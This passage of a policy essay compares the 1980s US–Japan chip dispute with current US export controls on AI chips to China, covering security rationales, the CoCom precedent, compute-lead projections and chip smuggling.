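The American chip industry started the dispute with Japan. In *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* (2020), the economist Chad Bown found that during the first years of the conflict with China, the industry opposed the measures against China and was drawn into a dispute it had not started. Many of the chips hit by Trump's tariffs were American firms' products, which they had sent to China for assembly and testing. American suppliers then lost a large customer when the United States restricted exports to Huawei.

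Bown's study appeared two years before the October 2022 rules, so it does not cover the industry's reaction to them. Later events mostly fit his account. Morrison Foerster mentions industry protests among the reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia's new leaders sound more resigned. Harvey Jones, who became the company's first chair in November, said its board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

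American chip buyers have also changed sides. Computer makers fought the 1986 price floors because they had to pay the higher prices. Today's export controls do not raise chip prices for American AI developers, and they hold back some of their Chinese competitors. Anthropic, one of the largest of these developers, publicly argued for stricter controls in 2025.

This reversal affects how the conflict could end. A government acting on its chipmakers' complaints can stop when the companies are satisfied. Better sales in China would satisfy Nvidia, but officials who want the largest possible lead would see the same sales as a failure.

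### Third countries and the CoCom precedent

Both the 1986 agreement and today's export controls reach beyond the two main countries, but the means of enforcement are much stronger today. The 1986 agreement relied on MITI to monitor sales to third countries, while export controls don't require the Chinese government's help. Washington can threaten a Taiwanese or Malaysian company directly because that company depends on American technology.

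A closer precedent for the controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. CoCom withheld goods for security reasons and demanded no trade concessions in return. Japan was a member, so during the chip dispute it was both a target of American trade policy and a partner in American export controls. The congressmen who smashed a Toshiba radio in 1987 were angry that a Toshiba subsidiary had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could help make submarines quieter.

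That affair supports the first of three lessons one might take from CoCom, that controls need allies. That lesson applies well to China. BIS imposed the 2022 limits alone, though Kendler acknowledged that multilateral controls work better. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. Without those restrictions, Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Japanese or Dutch ones.

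CoCom's history also suggests that governments should control only a few important goods. Its members drastically shortened their lists in 1990, after years of disputes over ordinary commercial technology. Kendler said that the 2022 rules covered only the most advanced chips at the time. But the performance threshold of 4,800 has stayed the same as chips have improved, so it covers a growing share of the market. Each attempt to close a gap has also extended the rules to more countries and companies.

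CoCom's export controls were probably only part of the reason the Soviet Union stayed behind in computing for decades. Soviet planners chose to copy Western chips, which meant they were always following someone else, and their factories had few civilian customers to learn from. China, by contrast, has private chip designers, a vast electronics industry and companies waiting to buy more AI chips than Huawei can make. CoCom is a better guide than the 1986 agreement to how export controls work, but Japan's commercial chip industry is more useful for understanding how China might respond.

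### Delay without leadership

Wessner's argument that controls can delay China but cannot secure American leadership does not depend on either precedent. Withholding machines and memory slows Chinese firms but does not improve American chips, and it takes away revenue that American chipmakers could spend on research. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory is good evidence of delay, since it is largely due to the controls. The evidence that the controls hurt American research is weaker, because Nvidia has continued to grow with hardly any sales to Chinese data centres.

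Kendler's goal of the largest possible lead is also more modest than permanent leadership. A delay of a few years could outweigh the controls' drawbacks if those years matter more than later ones. Wessner is right that controls alone cannot keep the United States ahead indefinitely, but this objection is decisive only against arguments that assume they can.

The difference in tools most weakens the claim that Japan's experience shows American pressure can break a rival's chip industry. The United States never denied Japan the machines and materials it needed, so Japan's decline doesn't show what happens when a country is cut off from them. Controls might still cripple China's chipmakers, but the evidence for that has to come from China itself or from cases such as ZTE.

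Export controls can backfire, as the 1980s trade deals did, but in a different way. The 1986 agreement helped Japanese exporters by raising prices, whereas export controls can help Chinese firms by removing their strongest foreign competitor. The claim that innovation decides the outcome does not depend on which tool is used.

The lesson that the alarm over Japan was overblown doesn't depend on the choice of tool, since Japan's bubble would have burst under either trade deals or export controls. But the choice does change the consequences of a false alarm. By the time fear of Japan faded, the tariffs were already gone and the agreement was due to expire. If fear of China proves exaggerated, the controls will stay in force until an American government repeals them.

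## Do military uses and AI raise the stakes above those of the 1980s?

American officials justify the export controls by what China's armed forces could do with AI chips and, increasingly, by what AI itself might become.

In his article for the Institute of Geoeconomics, Nadeau calls military ambition perhaps the most obvious difference between Japan and China. Japan was a treaty ally, and America's military rival was the Soviet Union. The Pentagon worried at most that American weapons would depend on Japanese parts. China openly ties its chip industry to military modernisation and uses advanced technology for repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Americans see Chinese chips as part of a much wider challenge than the trade problem posed by Japanese chips.

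### The security case for the 2022 controls

At the start of its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China's armed forces were using advanced computers to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan logistics and run autonomous systems for jamming and signals intelligence. It said they also used them to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Four of the 28 organisations singled out in the rule had worked on supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear explosives. BIS also objected to the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens.

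China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and defence research, and BIS argued that this makes it hard to tell which products will reach the army. The licence requirement for American engineers therefore applies even when they can't find out what a Chinese factory's chips are for. Nadeau points out that if any advanced product might have a military use, a control on military technology holds back almost every advanced product China makes.

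Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's adviser had called for the largest possible lead in advanced processors and memory chips, because so many other technologies depend on them. The sanctions on Russia also encouraged him. He said they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, denied that the rule's aim was the "economic destruction of China". In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said the rule covered only the chips needed for the best sensors, missile guidance and AI, and he had no problem with China making chips for airbags. A Carnegie Endowment researcher asked whether the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that such effects could be a consideration but national security would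 trump them.

It is less clear how much China's armed forces need AI chips. In Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller said that most of the chips in a missile are as simple as the ones that open a car window. More advanced chips might let the missile dodge countermeasures where GPS is jammed, and some of the most advanced are in the data centres that help to guide and train weapons. Miller knew of no single chip whose absence would halt China's military modernisation. With worse chips, designers have to compromise on performance, power use and reliability.

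Public evidence of military purchases is also thin. Researchers at CSET (2022) searched thousands of Chinese purchase records and found 97 American-designed AI chips that the military had bought through intermediaries, about enough for a dozen AI servers. The real number is probably much higher, since secret purchases don't appear in public contracts and an army can use a civilian company's data centre.

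### What Americans feared in the 1980s

American officials also saw a security problem in Japan's success. A Defense Science Board task force interviewed some 50 experts for the Pentagon. Its report, *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), argued that American forces were outnumbered and relied on better weapons, which needed the best chips. Only companies that made chips in huge volumes for commercial customers could keep up with the technology, and Japan was taking over that business. The Pentagon bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value, too little to sustain an American industry by itself.

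The task force found that foreign factories had made, packaged or tested up to "several tens of percent" of the chips in the newest American weapons. It feared the United States might lose access to such chips in wartime. *Can the U.S. Semiconductor Industry be Helped?* (Arena, 1987), a paper for a State Department seminar, gave a commercial example. All the memory chips in the Cray-2 supercomputer came from Japan, and Cray had trouble getting one chip from Hitachi, its only supplier of that chip and one of its main competitors.

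The American chip industry had its own reasons to welcome the warning, since the task force proposed that the Pentagon spend about $200 million a year on a manufacturing consortium, an idea that led to SEMATECH. But the concern was not limited to the industry. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten opposed putting the Pentagon in charge of rescuing the industry but accepted that dependence on foreign electronics was dangerous.

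Officials applied the same reasoning to Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild, which Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. The next year Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. The Toshiba affair was more serious because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold machine tools to an adversary, the Soviet Union. Congress banned the subsidiary's products from the United States for three years.

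Americans also worried about Japanese AI. In 1982 MITI launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason from stored facts and rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the project might give Japan control of the computer industry. The Pentagon's research agency began a large AI programme the same year. MITI's project ended without commercial success, partly because ordinary computers had improved faster than its specialised machines.

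Security was therefore part of the dispute with Japan from early on. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, goes further, arguing that today's stakes are different but "not necessarily higher", since chips have powered the key strategic technologies of every decade since the 1960s. But his most serious example is the Soviet Union, which he believes lost the Cold War because it could not get American chip technology. Japan was an American ally, so the Soviet example does not show that the stakes were as high in the chip rivalry with Japan.

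In 1987, the Defense Science Board did not consider foreign chips a critical problem as long as American factories could replace them in time. It was more worried that production might move to countries where the Soviet Union could easily get the technology. A government that fears losing its supply can stockpile chips or pay for factories at home, and neither remedy requires weakening the supplier. If it instead fears what an adversary will do with the chips, it must withhold them, build defences or negotiate limits on their use.

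Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss such limits. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says China's account of the meeting gives little detail. The United States had no reason to ask Japan for such a promise.

### Why a lead in compute might last

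Most weapons need only ordinary chips, so the military argument does not fully explain why American officials want the largest possible lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains the rest by arguing that the controls are really about advanced AI. Estevez took a similar view after leaving office, saying in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that the national security establishment worries about "the outcome of those chips", meaning AI useful to the military.

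Developers make AI models more capable partly by using more compute, the total processing power available for training and running them. According to CSIS, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors, and by 2030 a leading model might need millions. David Feith of the Hudson Institute likewise told Congress in *AI American Dream* that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale".

Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Once a model can do a person's job, each copy adds roughly one worker. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could therefore run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every AI attacker that China deployed.

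Some of these workers could do AI research. A company with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, although some experiments must wait for earlier ones to finish. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If both labs started at the same point, the American lab would do in a year what would take the Chinese lab almost 23 months.

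Faster research produces better AI models, which speed up the next round of research. Under full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help, so a lab that started a few months behind might fall further behind with each round. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but may be getting close. The leader would keep its lead only if models improved at least as fast as new ideas became harder to find, and if it kept its work secret. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal the models or train its own on their answers.

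Memory chips cannot design better memory chips, so Japan's lead in DRAM did not reinforce itself in this way. But the Defense Science Board did expect the lead to spread. It argued that DRAM set the pace for all chip technology, so the production of microprocessors and chipmaking machines would probably follow DRAM abroad. The argument was plausible, and much of the machine business did move to Japan. But the board was wrong about microprocessors, which became the basis of the American recovery.

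The argument that AI raises the stakes assumes that a lead in computing power produces a similar lead in AI capability, which may be wrong. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the top Chinese models several months or more behind. On either assessment, a very large lead in computing power has so far produced at most a small lead in models. Efficiency is one reason. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model at a fraction of the computing cost.

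Another reason is that each country divides its compute among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued that what matters is how much compute a single project can use, and put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. China could therefore catch up, or take the lead, if it pooled its chips better than the United States did. These explanations mean that the size of the compute gap is a poor measure of the lead in AI, but they don't refute the argument from recursive self-improvement, because compute could matter much more once AI does most of the research.

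### Two policies and the compute gap

Rhodium describes two camps in Washington. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead before full recursive self-improvement. They also argue that it can slow its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* warns that without strict controls, American compute could help China catch up and spread automated repression. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies regard recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development and want to keep China dependent on American chips. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

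In its December 2026 analysis, Rhodium projects how each policy would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American AI compute through the largest US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts these rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The 2030 projections also depend on how quickly China's own chip production grows.

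| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, instead of 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says neither policy makes sense unless Washington first stops chip smuggling and unregulated rentals. It expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

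For any given rate of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead than the transactional policy does. But critics of the controls think the policy itself affects production, because restrictions push China to build its own chips and sales keep it dependent. If they are right, strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth should be compared with the transactional policy with slow growth. Both lead to a fivefold gap in 2030, but strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, which would be very valuable if full recursive self-improvement arrived around then.

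### If AI's effects come gradually

A large lead in 2027 matters less if AI changes economies and armies slowly. Countries would then benefit mainly by putting AI to use, which takes years, so a rival would have time to catch up. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies focus mostly on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. That focus may be changing. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

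Critics also argue that broad controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and weaken American companies without measurably improving security. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* presents this view alongside the case for tighter controls. Miller replied in his Noahpinion interview that Chinese leaders had been pursuing self-reliance since at least 2014, before these controls. He also saw no sign that the controls had increased Beijing's spending on chips.

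Miller is right that the 2022 controls did not create the goal, but American pressure probably did make China try harder. Beijing changed its strategy when the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, and China's third national chip fund came after the interview. Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that the extra effort has not yet produced enough advanced chips.

### What the stakes change

The military stakes largely undermine the argument that alarm about China is overblown because alarm about Japan was. Japan's slump reassured Americans because they had mainly feared its economic strength. A slump in China would not stop its armed forces from using AI. The Soviet economy stagnated for years while the Soviet Union remained America's main military rival. The experience of the 1980s is still a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those about AI.

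The lesson from the 1980s that innovation decides the outcome still holds, but recursive self-improvement would complicate it. If AI systems came to do most of the research, a country without enough compute would innovate more slowly, so export controls could affect the outcome by slowing that country's innovation.

High stakes do not show that American pressure can break China's chip industry or even keep foreign chips out of China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China.

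Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Grunewald. American authorities also suspected it of smuggling chips into China. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List only in late November 2026, more than four years after the controls began.
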